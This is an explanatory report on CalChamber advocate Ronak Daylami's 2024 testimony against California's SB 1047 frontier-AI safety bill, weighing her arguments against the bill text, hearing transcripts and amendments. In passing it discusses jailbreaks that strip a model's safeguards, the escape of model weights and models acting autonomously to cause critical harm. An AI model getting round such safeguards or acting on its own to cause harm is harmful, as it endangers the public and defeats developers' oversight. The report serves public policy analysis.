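# Ronak Daylami's testimony against California's AI safety bill SB 1047

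## Who is Ronak Daylami, and what was the bill she opposed?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to check them for catastrophic risks and take precautions against those risks. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco carried it through the Legislature in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Ronak Daylami argued against it in two committee hearings, one in each house, on behalf of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's main business association.

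Daylami is an attorney who worked in the state Capitol for nearly ten years. Her last job there was as chief consultant (the senior policy aide) to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. She then became senior counsel at the law firm Nielsen Merksamer, where she specialized in privacy, state regulation of business and the legislative process. CalChamber (2022) announced in March of that year that it had hired her as a policy advocate on privacy. CalChamber's April 2024 report on SB 1047 listed her as its staff contact and said that, in her committee job, she had advised the chairman during the negotiation and passage of the California Consumer Privacy Act. In June 2024 she testified in the Assembly before the committee she had worked for, on the kind of bill she had helped it handle.

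CalChamber promoted Daylami to vice president for advocacy in October 2025, with responsibility for privacy, cybersecurity and emerging technologies, according to its staff biography, *Ronak Daylami*. Two months later, Newsom launched a California Innovation Council to advise on technology policy, and CalChamber (2025) reported that she would serve on the council's working group for technology, economic development and the workforce.

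### The bill as it stood in March 2024

Daylami first testified against the March 20, 2024 version of the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a 38-page staff analysis, goes through that version provision by provision. Amendments in the spring and in June changed much of the text described below, so an objection that applied to the bill in April did not necessarily apply in the summer.

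The bill's main duties fell on developers of "covered models." A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), or if common benchmarks suggested that it would perform about as well as a model of that size. Wiener told the committee's staff that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and that training a covered model would cost more than $100 million. The 10^26 threshold matched one in President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of very large models to report to the federal government. The bill included the benchmark test because training grows more efficient, so a later developer might build an equally capable model with less computation. The staff pointed out that the bill didn't specify who would decide which benchmarks counted.

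What developers had to look for was a "hazardous capability." The bill listed these harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million or more in damage;
- conduct by a model acting on its own that would be a crime if a person did it, with damage on the same scale;
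- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A model had the capability only if people could use it to enable such a harm and the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model by training it further on new data.

The bill centered on the positive safety determination, a developer's finding that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for later modifications. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make that finding. If it could, it certified the finding under penalty of perjury and sent it, with the reasons for it, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

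A developer that could not make the finding could still train the model if it met certain conditions. It needed cybersecurity good enough to prevent the theft or escape of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It had to build in a "kill switch" that could fully shut down the model, all copies and all models that others had built from it. It had to write a safety and security protocol that included its testing procedures, give the division a copy, put senior staff in charge of carrying it out and review it every year. It also had to follow "covered guidance," a broad category that included federal standards, the division's own guidance and industry best practices. The bill prohibited training only if, despite these measures, there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The Senate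 Judiciary Committee's staff thought most developers would have to meet these conditions, since few could vouch for a powerful model before it existed.

After training, the developer tested the model under its protocol to reassess whether it qualified for a positive safety determination. If it did, the developer sent the division a certificate with its method and findings. If it did not, the developer could still release the model, but only with reasonable safeguards to stop people from using it, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. The developer also had to place reasonable requirements on those who built derivatives and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that any harm could be traced to the model and the user responsible. Here too, it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Through these release duties, the bill dealt with downstream misuse, meaning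 harm that someone other than the developer does with a model. This became one of Daylami's main complaints in both houses.

Even after release, developers had to keep re-examining their safeguards and report safety incidents to the division within 72 hours. Those without a positive safety determination also had to certify their compliance each year in a document signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. A developer that made a good-faith error in its determination remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had fixed the problem.

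The bill required no state license or advance approval. The Frontier Model Division, a unit of the California Department of Technology, would receive the certificates and protocols, publish incident reports with names removed, issue guidance, and accredit outside auditors. It would also advise the Attorney General, who would enforce the bill. The Attorney General could sue for an injunction, a full shutdown, damages for people harmed, or deletion of the model and its weights, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

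The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to learn the identity and business purpose of any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and to keep those records for seven years. These companies and the developers had to publish uniform prices. The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported violations to the Attorney General.

The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research into the safe deployment of large models and for people who could not afford that much computing power. To show the gap in computing resources, the analysis quoted a Washington Post report that Meta was aiming to buy 350,000 specialized chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. The proposal drew little criticism, and even Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, commended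 CalCompute.

### How a committee hears a bill

CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization, publishes transcripts of California's legislative hearings. In its transcript of the April 2 hearing, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the chair, Thomas Umberg, opens by explaining the rules. The bill's author presents it first. Two primary witnesses in support then get two minutes each, and other supporters may come to the microphone to give only their name, affiliation and position. Opponents follow under the same rules. Members then ask questions and comment, the author closes, and the secretary calls the roll. Witnesses who have used their two minutes speak again only if the members want to hear more.

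The Assembly works in much the same way. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced the two-minute limit at the June 18 hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). At the same committee's July 2 hearing, she said the limit was there to manage time (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024).

Members come and go during hearings because they sit on several committees that meet at once, and Wiener apologized to the public for this in July. A chair can leave a vote open so that absent members can add theirs later. On April 2, Umberg had left before the roll call on SB 1047, and the senator standing in for him kept the roll open. On June 18, the bill had five votes when Bauer-Kahan put it "on call" for the absentees. *CA SB1047*, from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists eight in the final tally.

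Daylami's whole statement on April 2 was about 300 words, which is as much as a person can say in two minutes. That was enough time to name half a dozen objections, but hardly enough to quote a clause, explain how it would work and show what was wrong with it. People had asked Umberg to allow more testimony on SB 1047, which he called one of the most important bills of the year, but he kept to the usual limit and invited written material instead. He held both sides to the limit. He told a supporter to wrap up, and an opponent from Chamber of Progress ran out of time mid-sentence.

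CalChamber made its detailed argument in a letter, to which Daylami twice referred the senators. The bill would have required developers to report a model that kept up a course of "unsafe" behavior without a user's request, and CalChamber objected in the letter that the bill never defined "unsafe." The objection was precise enough for a drafter to act on, but Daylami had no time to raise it in either of her statements.

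Writing also lets someone check the argument. The coalition of business groups that CalChamber led told the committee that the bill trapped developers in a "catch-22" because they could not train a model without a positive safety determination, and could not make the determination without training the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer only had to determine whether it *could* make the finding, and if it could not, it could still train the model under the safeguards. The staff were right about the wording. An exchange like this takes about a page from each side, so it would be unlikely in oral testimony.

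The short list of objections was evidently CalChamber's chosen message as well as a product of the time limit. On April 23 the Senate Governmental Organization Committee took up the bill, and CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024) records Ben Golombek as CalChamber's witness. He said he was filling in for a colleague, whom he did not name, who was held up in another committee. The vice chair told him he could have four minutes because he was the only primary witness against the bill. Golombek said he would not need them, and gave a statement that closely followed Daylami's from three weeks earlier, in places word for word. He added that the state should wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work, and that many of CalChamber's nearly 15,000 members were small businesses. The committee put off its vote because too few members were present.

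### Who spoke for CalChamber

Daylami was CalChamber's witness at two of the five hearings below.

| Date (2024) | Committee | CalChamber's witness |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary | Ronak Daylami |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization | Ben Golombek |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations | None |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | Ronak Daylami |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary | Laura Bennett |

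In the May 6 hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), Wiener waives his presentation, nobody comes forward against SB 1047, and the chair moves it to the suspense file, where the committee holds bills that would cost the state money for a later decision. The lack of testimony against the bill does not mean that the opposition had softened. The committee had 99 measures on its agenda that day and wanted to hear only about their cost to the state. Two days later, an industry coalition sent the committee a letter, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), opposing the bill as amended on April 30.

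Laura Bennett, not Daylami, testified for CalChamber at the July 2 hearing; she introduces herself as its witness in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). This hearing is the one most likely to cause confusion, because CalChamber's position there was much the same as Daylami's two weeks earlier. Bennett's arguments that morning included a comparison between AI developers and the makers of car engines.

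## What did Daylami argue in the Senate, and how did Wiener and the senators respond?

Daylami spoke once at the Senate Judiciary hearing on April 2, 2024, and no senator asked her a question. Wiener never answered her directly, but he addressed most of her points, some in his opening speech before she spoke and others in replies to senators with similar worries.

She began by thanking Wiener and his staff for their work and said that CalChamber shared the goal of safe and responsible AI. According to CalMatters' transcript, her concerns were about "workability issues and consequences thereof." The other main opponent, Chamber of Progress (2024), called the threats behind the bill "imagined," with "no basis in reality," in a letter to the committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff answered by quoting Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who had endorsed the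 bill. CalChamber accepted that AI carried real risks, so that answer didn't address its objections. It disagreed with Wiener about how to write the rules and which government should write them.

Daylami argued her case more fully in a letter that CalChamber (2024) sent the committee on March 26, which she signed on behalf of eight business groups.

### Vague and infeasible standards

Daylami testified that the bill's requirements were "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible," and gave "positive safety determination" and "hazardous capability" as examples. CalChamber objected in a letter that nobody could tell how close to a hazardous capability was too close, or what counted as a "reasonable margin for safety."

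That was a fair reading. The bill offered one shortcut, which let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities." But a model larger than any yet built would rarely pass that test, so the vague wording would apply to the models Wiener had in mind.

CalChamber objected to both tests in the definition of a covered model. It wrote that the threshold of 10^26 operations would be obsolete within a year, and that the alternative test, based on benchmarks, gave developers "little to no certainty." It is hard to fix both problems at once, because a test flexible enough to keep up with the technology gives developers less certainty than a fixed number. Wiener made much the same point when Umberg told him the bill was "a bit vague." He said some people would criticize the definitions as imprecise,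 but "if we're too precise, then we lock ourselves in." He was willing to discuss Umberg's idea of letting the Frontier Model Division change the metrics.

In the same paragraph of its letter, CalChamber made a better argument, which no senator addressed. It wrote that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, because a small model can present greater risks than a large one and the bill would not cover the small one.

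The committee's staff partly agreed with CalChamber. They called the language on covered guidance "arguably overly vague" and noted that the word "reasonable," though common in tort law, appeared in so many of the bill's standards that people might struggle to interpret them. They wanted concrete benchmarks to help both prosecutors and developers. Wiener had promised to keep working on the wording.

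CalChamber had less support for "infeasible" than for "vague," though "infeasible" is the stronger charge. Its letter based that charge largely on the mistaken "catch-22." Most developers may have been unable to make the determination before training, but that did not make compliance impossible.

### Jailbreaks and other people's misuse

Daylami then said the bill focused almost exclusively on developers. She said they would be liable for failing to block "any and all conceivably harmful uses" of a model, even when a third party "effectively jailbreaks" it by getting around the developer's safeguards.

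She had grounds for bringing up jailbreaks, since the bill counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified a model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February, defines "posttraining modification" to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse," and those words were still in the bill in April. Before calling a model safe, a developer therefore had to consider what it could do once someone had removed the safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

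Daylami's "any and all" overstated the duty, though, because this rule was about testing and did not make a developer liable for every jailbreak. At release, the bill required only reasonable precautions against critical harms. If someone jailbroke a model to write scam emails, the developer would have breached no duty under these provisions, because the harm would fall far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. If someone jailbroke the model to make a biological weapon, the developer's liability would depend on whether its safeguards had been reasonable.

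CalChamber proposed in its letter that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm," not with a developer who could not have foreseen it. The bill did not change the user's liability under other laws. For deciding whether a developer had made an unreasonable determination, the bill counted a risk as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the federal AI Safety Institute, had already identified it. The argument for also putting a duty on the developer is that a person planning mass murder is unlikely to fear a lawsuit or be able to pay the damages, while the developer can take precautions.

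CalChamber had a stronger argument about open-source models, whose developers cannot recall the weights they release. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy on devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person," without specifying which person. An open-source company could comply by turning off its own copies if this meant the developer, but could never comply if it meant anyone who had downloaded the model. CalChamber also claimed that the duty to report safety incidents would force developers to monitor all downstream uses. This was less convincing, because the 72-hour deadline started when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that pointed to one.

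### What a violation could cost

Daylami mentioned "significant liability exposure" but gave the senators no figures. In the letter and in an article it published three days after the hearing, CalChamber quoted the bill's maximum civil penalties and warned that they could reach "many millions."

The arithmetic supports that. If a developer spent $100 million on a model, not counting labor, a court could impose a penalty of up to $10 million (10 percent) for a first violation and up to $30 million (30 percent) for a later one. If the $100 million included $20 million in salaries, the maximums would fall to $8 million and $24 million. They would rise with the cost of the model, so a developer that spent $1 billion on computing could face a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation.

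Whether the penalty is excessive depends on what the developer did. A $10 million penalty is small for a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage. But the penalty clause, unlike the one on injunctions and the deletion of models, did not require harm or an imminent threat, so a court could in principle have fined a developer just for breaking the rules. CalChamber did not make this argument, though it would have helped its case.

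It complained instead about criminal liability. Developers had to certify their determinations under penalty of perjury, but it considered the necessary certainty "impracticable if not impossible to obtain." Perjury generally requires knowingly lying, so an honest mistake in a certificate would not ordinarily be a crime. An executive who signed a confident statement without good grounds for it faced a greater risk.

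### Innovation and dangerous models from elsewhere

Daylami told the committee that the uncertainty, compliance costs and liability, together with the rules on open source and computing clusters, would discourage innovation. In its letter, CalChamber complained that the bill did not explain what it meant to "operate" a cluster. The operator could be the owner of the machines, the software that ran them, or an "instance," a customer's share of the system.

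Daylami's most striking claim was that the bill could leave Californians less safe. She argued that it would hold back businesses in the state and so stop them from developing AI that could protect people from "dangerous models developed in territories beyond our control." She gave no example, and the letter contained none. Her argument holds only if defenders need models large enough for the bill to cover and the bill would prevent or seriously delay those models. The first condition is plausible because larger models tend to be more capable, but the second is doubtful. The bill let developers train and release powerful models as long as they took precautions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out that seven leading companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already promised the White House similar precautions, such as testing models before release and protecting the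 weights from theft. For those companies, the new burden would have come mainly from the certificates and penalties.

Wiener argued the opposite in his opening, saying that good safety "absolutely enhances innovation" because people will adopt a new technology only if they trust it. He also said that the bill covered only models more powerful than any that existed, and that many startups supported it. He had no more evidence than Daylami about how the bill would affect investment, but he could name supporters, including Imbue, a startup that he said the bill would cover.

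### One state acting alone

Daylami ended by asking for national consistency and warning against adding confusion to a regulatory landscape that was "already fragmenting." In the letter, CalChamber pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order and to the testing guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing. It wanted California to let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. It also called the bill "more far-reaching than anything seen to date" in federal guidance or other countries' laws.

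The bill was closer to federal policy than this suggests, since it used the executive order's threshold and required developers to consider NIST's guidance. Conflict was more likely to come later, if the Frontier Model Division issued guidance that differed from NIST's or if other states passed their own versions of the bill.

Wiener had already addressed this argument in his opening, saying it would be great if Congress handled the matter but asking, "how many laws has Congress passed around social media and data privacy?" He later recalled his 2018 net neutrality law, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Lobbyists had told him then to leave the issue to Congress, and six years later Congress still had not acted. He said that if Congress ever passed an AI law, it could override California's.

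Senator Dave Min worried that the state might not be able to regulate AI competently. He had a background in banking, where people often see state regulators as less competent than federal ones, partly because states pay less, and he cited California's handling of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. He feared that if the state did the work badly, companies could comply as a formality and then tell Washington that California already had a strong law, which might keep better federal rules from being written. Daylami, by contrast, thought a state law would clash with federal rules.

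Wiener replied that he was not asking a regulator to "micromanage AI." Some people wanted the bill to require a license, or government clearance before a company trained or released a model, but he had included neither. Developers would test their own models under clear rules, and the Attorney General could sue those that did not. He said this was much less intrusive than bank regulation. His reply answered part of Min's concern, though the Frontier Model Division would still have to write technical guidance that experts respected. Min supported the bill but urged Wiener to pare it down to what the state could do well, especially with so little money in the budget.

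Senator Roger Niello came closest to Daylami's position. He said that whatever rules California passed, the harms would still come if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. He would neither support nor oppose the bill as it stood, because other governments might follow California's lead. Wiener agreed that a treaty between the major countries would be ideal, and mentioned that the United States and Britain had just signed an agreement to work together on AI safety. He argued that California was a good place to start because so much of the industry was there. This suggests that a state law would reach many of the important developers, but it does not answer Niello's concern about other states and countries.

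Senator Aisha Wahab, who had worked in technology, was more willing to proceed. She agreed that governments could not compete with the private sector for talent, and saw this as a reason to start investing. She called the bill "a starting point" and moved it for a vote.

### The chair's legal questions

Umberg supported the bill's aims but raised more objections than any other senator, and several concerned the uncertainty that Daylami had complained about. He doubted that everything could be in place by January 1, 2025. Wiener was willing to phase in some parts, as long as the safety tests took effect quickly.

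Umberg then questioned Wiener "lawyer to lawyer." Under the bill, the Attorney General was to sue on "reasonable cause" to believe that someone was breaking the law. Umberg asked whether that meant probable cause or reasonable suspicion, since those terms have settled meanings and "reasonable cause" does not. Wiener conceded the point and said he would define the phrase or remove it.

Umberg then raised concerns about joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one of several defendants pay the whole amount. He described a case in which an overseas company was 99 percent responsible for some harm and an American company 1 percent, but the American company could end up paying for everything. Wiener wanted to prevent a company from escaping liability because its partner was abroad, but he agreed to look for ways to guard against extreme results.

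One section of the bill also protected developers who made a good-faith error about a model's safety, while another withheld protection from those who relied on an "unreasonable" determination. Umberg saw a tension between the two, since a court could find a good-faith error unreasonable. Wiener said the provisions needed "some massaging and harmonization."

Umberg said that only two letters had arrived in opposition, but that he had received "a bazillion phone calls." He asked the opponents to explain the claim that the bill favored big companies over small ones. Daylami had not made this claim in her statement, and the Chamber of Progress witness, whose name the transcript spells Jess Meyers, answered. Meyers said that the bill regulated new models but not "derivative" ones based on models already on the market. Meyers argued that this would give established companies an advantage, and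 that newcomers would soon reach the threshold as computing improved.

The first half of this answer misdescribed the bill. Its main duties applied to any covered model that a developer trained independently, so Google's next large model would have faced the same rules as a startup's. The second half was sounder, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Umberg called the concern legitimate and asked for language to fix it, "not a concept." Wiener rejected the premise and said he was not agreeing to any amendment based on it. He had earlier said it was odd for Chamber of Progress, whose members included Google, Meta and Amazon, to warn that the bill would help big technology companies.

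### What changed after the hearing

The committee passed the bill, and within two weeks Wiener followed up on most of Umberg's questions with amendments. These appear in the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Issue | Change by April 16 |
|---|---|
| Reasonable cause | The Attorney General may sue on finding a violation, and no longer has to |
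| Joint and several liability | Removed for penalties in general, but kept for affiliated companies that arrange their structure to avoid liability |
| Good-faith errors | An error that the developer reports in time does not count as unreasonable |
| Covered guidance | Limited to relevant guidance from NIST and the division, and relevant industry best practices |
| Punitive damages | Expressly allowed |
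| Positive safety determination | Replaced by an optional "limited duty exemption" |

Wiener went through the amendments at the Senate Governmental Organization Committee on April 23, where Golombek spoke for CalChamber. According to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener said he had dropped the clause on joint and several liability because existing law already provided for it, and that he did not intend to take that liability "out of the equation." The change therefore did not settle Umberg's example of the company that was 1 percent responsible.

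Wiener also gave his clearest answer to the charge of infeasibility. "We're not asking for perfection," he told Senator Bob Archuleta, since nobody can reduce risk to zero. He said many companies already hired outsiders to try to break their models, and the bill would make sure all of them did such testing. The vice chair, Scott Wilk, had abstained in Judiciary because he felt the subject was over his head. After reading more about AI, he said he would support the bill and would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation."

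CalChamber still opposed the bill after the amendments. In the coalition's letter of May 8, which SIIA published, Daylami called the new exemption "a distinction without a difference." She was largely right, because the exemption's definition was almost word for word that of the positive safety determination, and a developer whose model did not qualify had to take essentially the same precautions as before. The coalition acknowledged that other amendments were more substantive but argued that none met its concerns and that punitive damages made matters worse.

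The May letter did not acknowledge some improvements to the bill, however. The April 16 text had narrowed the reporting requirement so that "unsafe" behavior counted only if it "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used." The letter repeated CalChamber's earlier objection to the word "unsafe" and quoted the definition without the new language, though it no longer mentioned the "catch-22."

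## What did Daylami argue in the Assembly Privacy Committee, and how did she answer questions?

After the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, Daylami testified against it before the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on June 18, 2024. The committee's staff had just rewritten much of the bill. The committee's analysis, by Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, gives the new text, and Wiener accepted the changes when he opened the hearing.

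According to CalMatters' transcript, Daylami called the amendments "the most substantial changes to the bill to date" and welcomed the simpler structure, but said CalChamber remained in "strong opposition" because they did little about its main concerns. She was still reviewing the amendments, which had come on short notice. Bauer-Kahan apologized for this, and Joe Patterson, the vice chair, said he had seen people outside his office the day before trying to work out what the amendments did.

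### What the amendments changed

| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption | Developers could certify that a model lacked hazardous capabilities and avoid most duties | Abolished |
| Training | Developers had to hold off if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No ban, but developers must take reasonable measures against such risks |
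| Release | Developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Release prohibited |
| Official guidance | Developers had to follow it | Developers must consider it |
| Computing threshold | Fixed at 10^26 operations | Frontier Model Division may change it from 2027 |
| Outside audits | Optional | Required before release from 2028 |
| Frontier Model Division | Part of the Department of Technology | Part of the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member board |

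CalChamber had some influence on the first change, which dropped the exemption. It repeated its mistaken "catch-22" argument in a letter to the Assembly committee. Unlike the Senate's staff, the committee's staff quoted the argument with approval. They also had their own reason for the change. The bill was based on the assumption that very large models were risky, so the staff saw little sense in exempting some of them.

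The result is very unlikely to have pleased CalChamber. The committee removed the exemption rather than making it easier to obtain, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks.

### Thresholds that the state could move

Daylami called the thresholds "arbitrary" and objected that the Frontier Model Division could now change them. That power was the obvious remedy for a problem CalChamber had raised in March, when it complained that a fixed number would soon be obsolete. The staff acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and that a model trained with a tenth as much computation might one day be capable of causing a critical harm.

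The division could use its new power only by issuing regulations, and it had to consider the scientific literature, accepted standards and the views of industry and open-source developers. It could not change the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train.

However, anyone who fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also became a developer, whatever the cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million. From 2027, the division could also lower the threshold. Wiener's assurance that the bill covered only models costing at least $100 million was therefore not quite right. Daylami did not mention this gap, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed it out in August in *Senate Bill 1047*, a letter to Wiener. A later amendment set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, according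 to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank.

### Responsibility for what others do with a model

The committee's own analysis supported Daylami's complaint about downstream misuse more than she had time to show. Under the amended bill, a company remained responsible for versions of its model that other people had fine-tuned using up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee's staff doubted that any company could guarantee its model's safety across so wide a range of modifications.

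The staff used GPT-4 as an example. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained it on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the original training data. A stranger could change a model's behavior with very little effort, and the original developer would still have duties for the result. The committee responded by letting the division revise the limit from 2027, so the problem would remain until then.

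Daylami overstated the liability when she called it "extensive and exclusive." Developers had to put reasonable safeguards in place, but under the bill "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty. The amendments also excluded harm from information already publicly accessible. The liability was not exclusive either, because users and computing companies still had their own legal duties.

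### Shutting down harmless uses

The amendments redefined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer." Daylami acknowledged that this clarified the requirement, but she still objected that a shutdown could reach "integrations of a model that are not dangerous." She said this was "not a risk-based approach."

Daylami was right about the bill's scope. The bill counted a copy of a model combined with other software as a derivative, so the definition would cover a harmless product running on a developer's servers. If the developer shut down everything, a hospital's scheduling tool could stop working along with a tool that someone was using to plan an attack.

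But the bill required only the *capability* to shut a model down. Each developer would state in its protocol when it would use the switch, and a court could order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The staff also noted that the switch could be in the hardware. A company can cut power to its own machines before it has a model to run on them, so it is hard to accept Daylami's description of the requirement as "impossible" before training.

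Bauer-Kahan said the new definition was meant to protect open-source developers, who had asked how they could shut down a model they no longer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, noting that the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives and not to "a covered model." That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the bill also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit would apply to a downloaded copy. The August version removed most of the doubt. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, the limit then applied to both models and derivatives.

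According to the Carnegie Endowment, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off. The limit on control did not resolve this separate concern. Businesses that depend on a developer's servers already run that risk, since the developer can withdraw the service, but a legal shutdown requirement could make them more aware of it.

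### Duties after training and open-source models

Daylami called the post-training obligations "unworkable" without saying which ones she meant. Most of those obligations, such as safeguards, tracing harm, yearly certificates and incident reports, had been in the bill since the spring.

Her complaint was probably strongest against the audits. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the industry had no standard measures of AI safety for auditors to apply, though the committee had allowed time to develop some, since the audit requirement would not start until 2028. Tracing harm to an open-source model would also be difficult after other people had copied and altered it, although the bill required this only "to the extent reasonably possible."

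Daylami said the liability made it "significantly risky" to develop AI in California, especially open-source AI. The shutdown amendment did not resolve this objection. Open-source developers cannot recall a model's weights, so they must judge the risk before release. The amended bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause a critical harm. This might have kept developers from releasing very capable open models. Supporters could reasonably answer that a model posing such a risk should not be public.

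### An assessment or a rule about technology?

Daylami finished by saying that "what is presented as a simple assessment" was "a roundabout regulation of the technology itself." The bill did ask for much more than an assessment. The findings could stop a release, and the bill also required cybersecurity, a shutdown capability, a written protocol, safeguards and eventually an audit. Wiener understated these requirements when he repeatedly told the committee that he was "simply asking for a safety evaluation."

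It is less clear that regulating the technology was a mistake. The alternative is to wait and punish harmful uses. Bauer-Kahan asked whether the law should wait for a catastrophe or try to prevent one. She believed that everyone in the room wanted to prevent one, and said nobody had complained to her about how the bill defined a critical harm. Daylami didn't object to that. By August, though, CalChamber was telling legislators in its California Chamber of Commerce *Floor Alert* (2024) that the definition was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. A phishing campaign would ordinarily have counted only if it was part of an attack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

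The other opposition witness, who ran a weather-forecasting company in San Diego and whom the transcript does not name, took the argument about technology further than Daylami did. The witness told the committee that AI was "linear algebra" and that the state should punish bad uses of mathematics instead of limiting mathematics. When Assemblymember Josh Hoover asked the opponents what a better balance would look like, Daylami did not answer. The other witness suggested that the state rely on its existing laws against fraud and cybercrime.

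### What testing would cost

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked how long it took to test a model for catastrophic dangers. Wiener turned to Chris Painter, policy director of METR. METR is a nonprofit that researches how to test AI models, and it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Painter said METR took no position on legislation.

His impression was that testing took "single-digit weeks" for the models then available. He put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions, depending on the company and its methods. If training cost $100 million, then:

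- $100,000 to $900,000 of testing would add 0.1 to 0.9 percent;
- $1 million to $9 million would add 1 to 9 percent.

Painter described the total as a single-digit percentage, "conservatively." This was the only cost estimate anyone gave at the hearing, and it weakens the claim that compliance would be prohibitively expensive. But it covered only the time and money needed for tests to find early evidence that a model *lacked* a dangerous capability. Investigating a capability that the tests did find could cost more, and lawyers, auditors, security and product delays would add to the total. Daylami did not estimate those costs, and nobody asked her to.

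Wiener also answered the charge that compliance was impossible by saying that the companies had already promised to do the testing. Ari Kagan, a witness for one of the bill's sponsors, said Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to similar steps at a summit in Seoul a month earlier. Their agreement is good evidence that they thought they could test their models, but it doesn't show that they could satisfy every clause of the bill. A company also takes less risk with a promise than with a duty that carries a penalty.

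### Would companies move to another state?

Irwin then asked the opponents what would happen if the bill slowed the development of advanced models. The weather forecaster said that small companies build on large models and would suffer if those models stopped improving. Daylami agreed and added that a business might choose to develop AI in "states next door that don't have these regulations."

Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring." He said the law would apply to companies that did business in California, wherever they built their models, as the state's privacy law does. He repeated this in Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two investment firms that had criticized the bill, and added that a developer would have to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy to escape the law.

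This was not in the bill's text, which defined a developer as a person who trained a covered model and did not mention doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders unless the legislature says otherwise, so a company could avoid the bill by leaving. That seems too confident for a company that still sold its model to Californians, since the release would then happen in California. The firm's argument was stronger for the duties before training. A court might well have doubted that California could tell a company in Nevada how to write a protocol for training a model there. One sentence about doing business in the state would have made Wiener's intention much clearer.

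Even on Wiener's reading, Daylami's warning had some basis, because a company could move its researchers for many reasons, and a legislature that regulates first may look likely to regulate again. But she had no example of a company planning to leave. Andreessen Horowitz later cited Apple and Meta, which had announced that they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Withholding products from California would hurt its residents, but these examples do not show companies moving their laboratories. In August, OpenAI also suggested that companies would leave, and Wiener called it a "tired argument," Fortune (2024) reported.

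### Was the liability really narrower than existing law?

Daylami acknowledged that liability was a matter for the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which would hear the bill next. She raised it anyway, saying "you cannot divorce" it from the bill's effect on innovation. Bauer-Kahan, who sat on both committees, accepted that they would discuss liability at both hearings.

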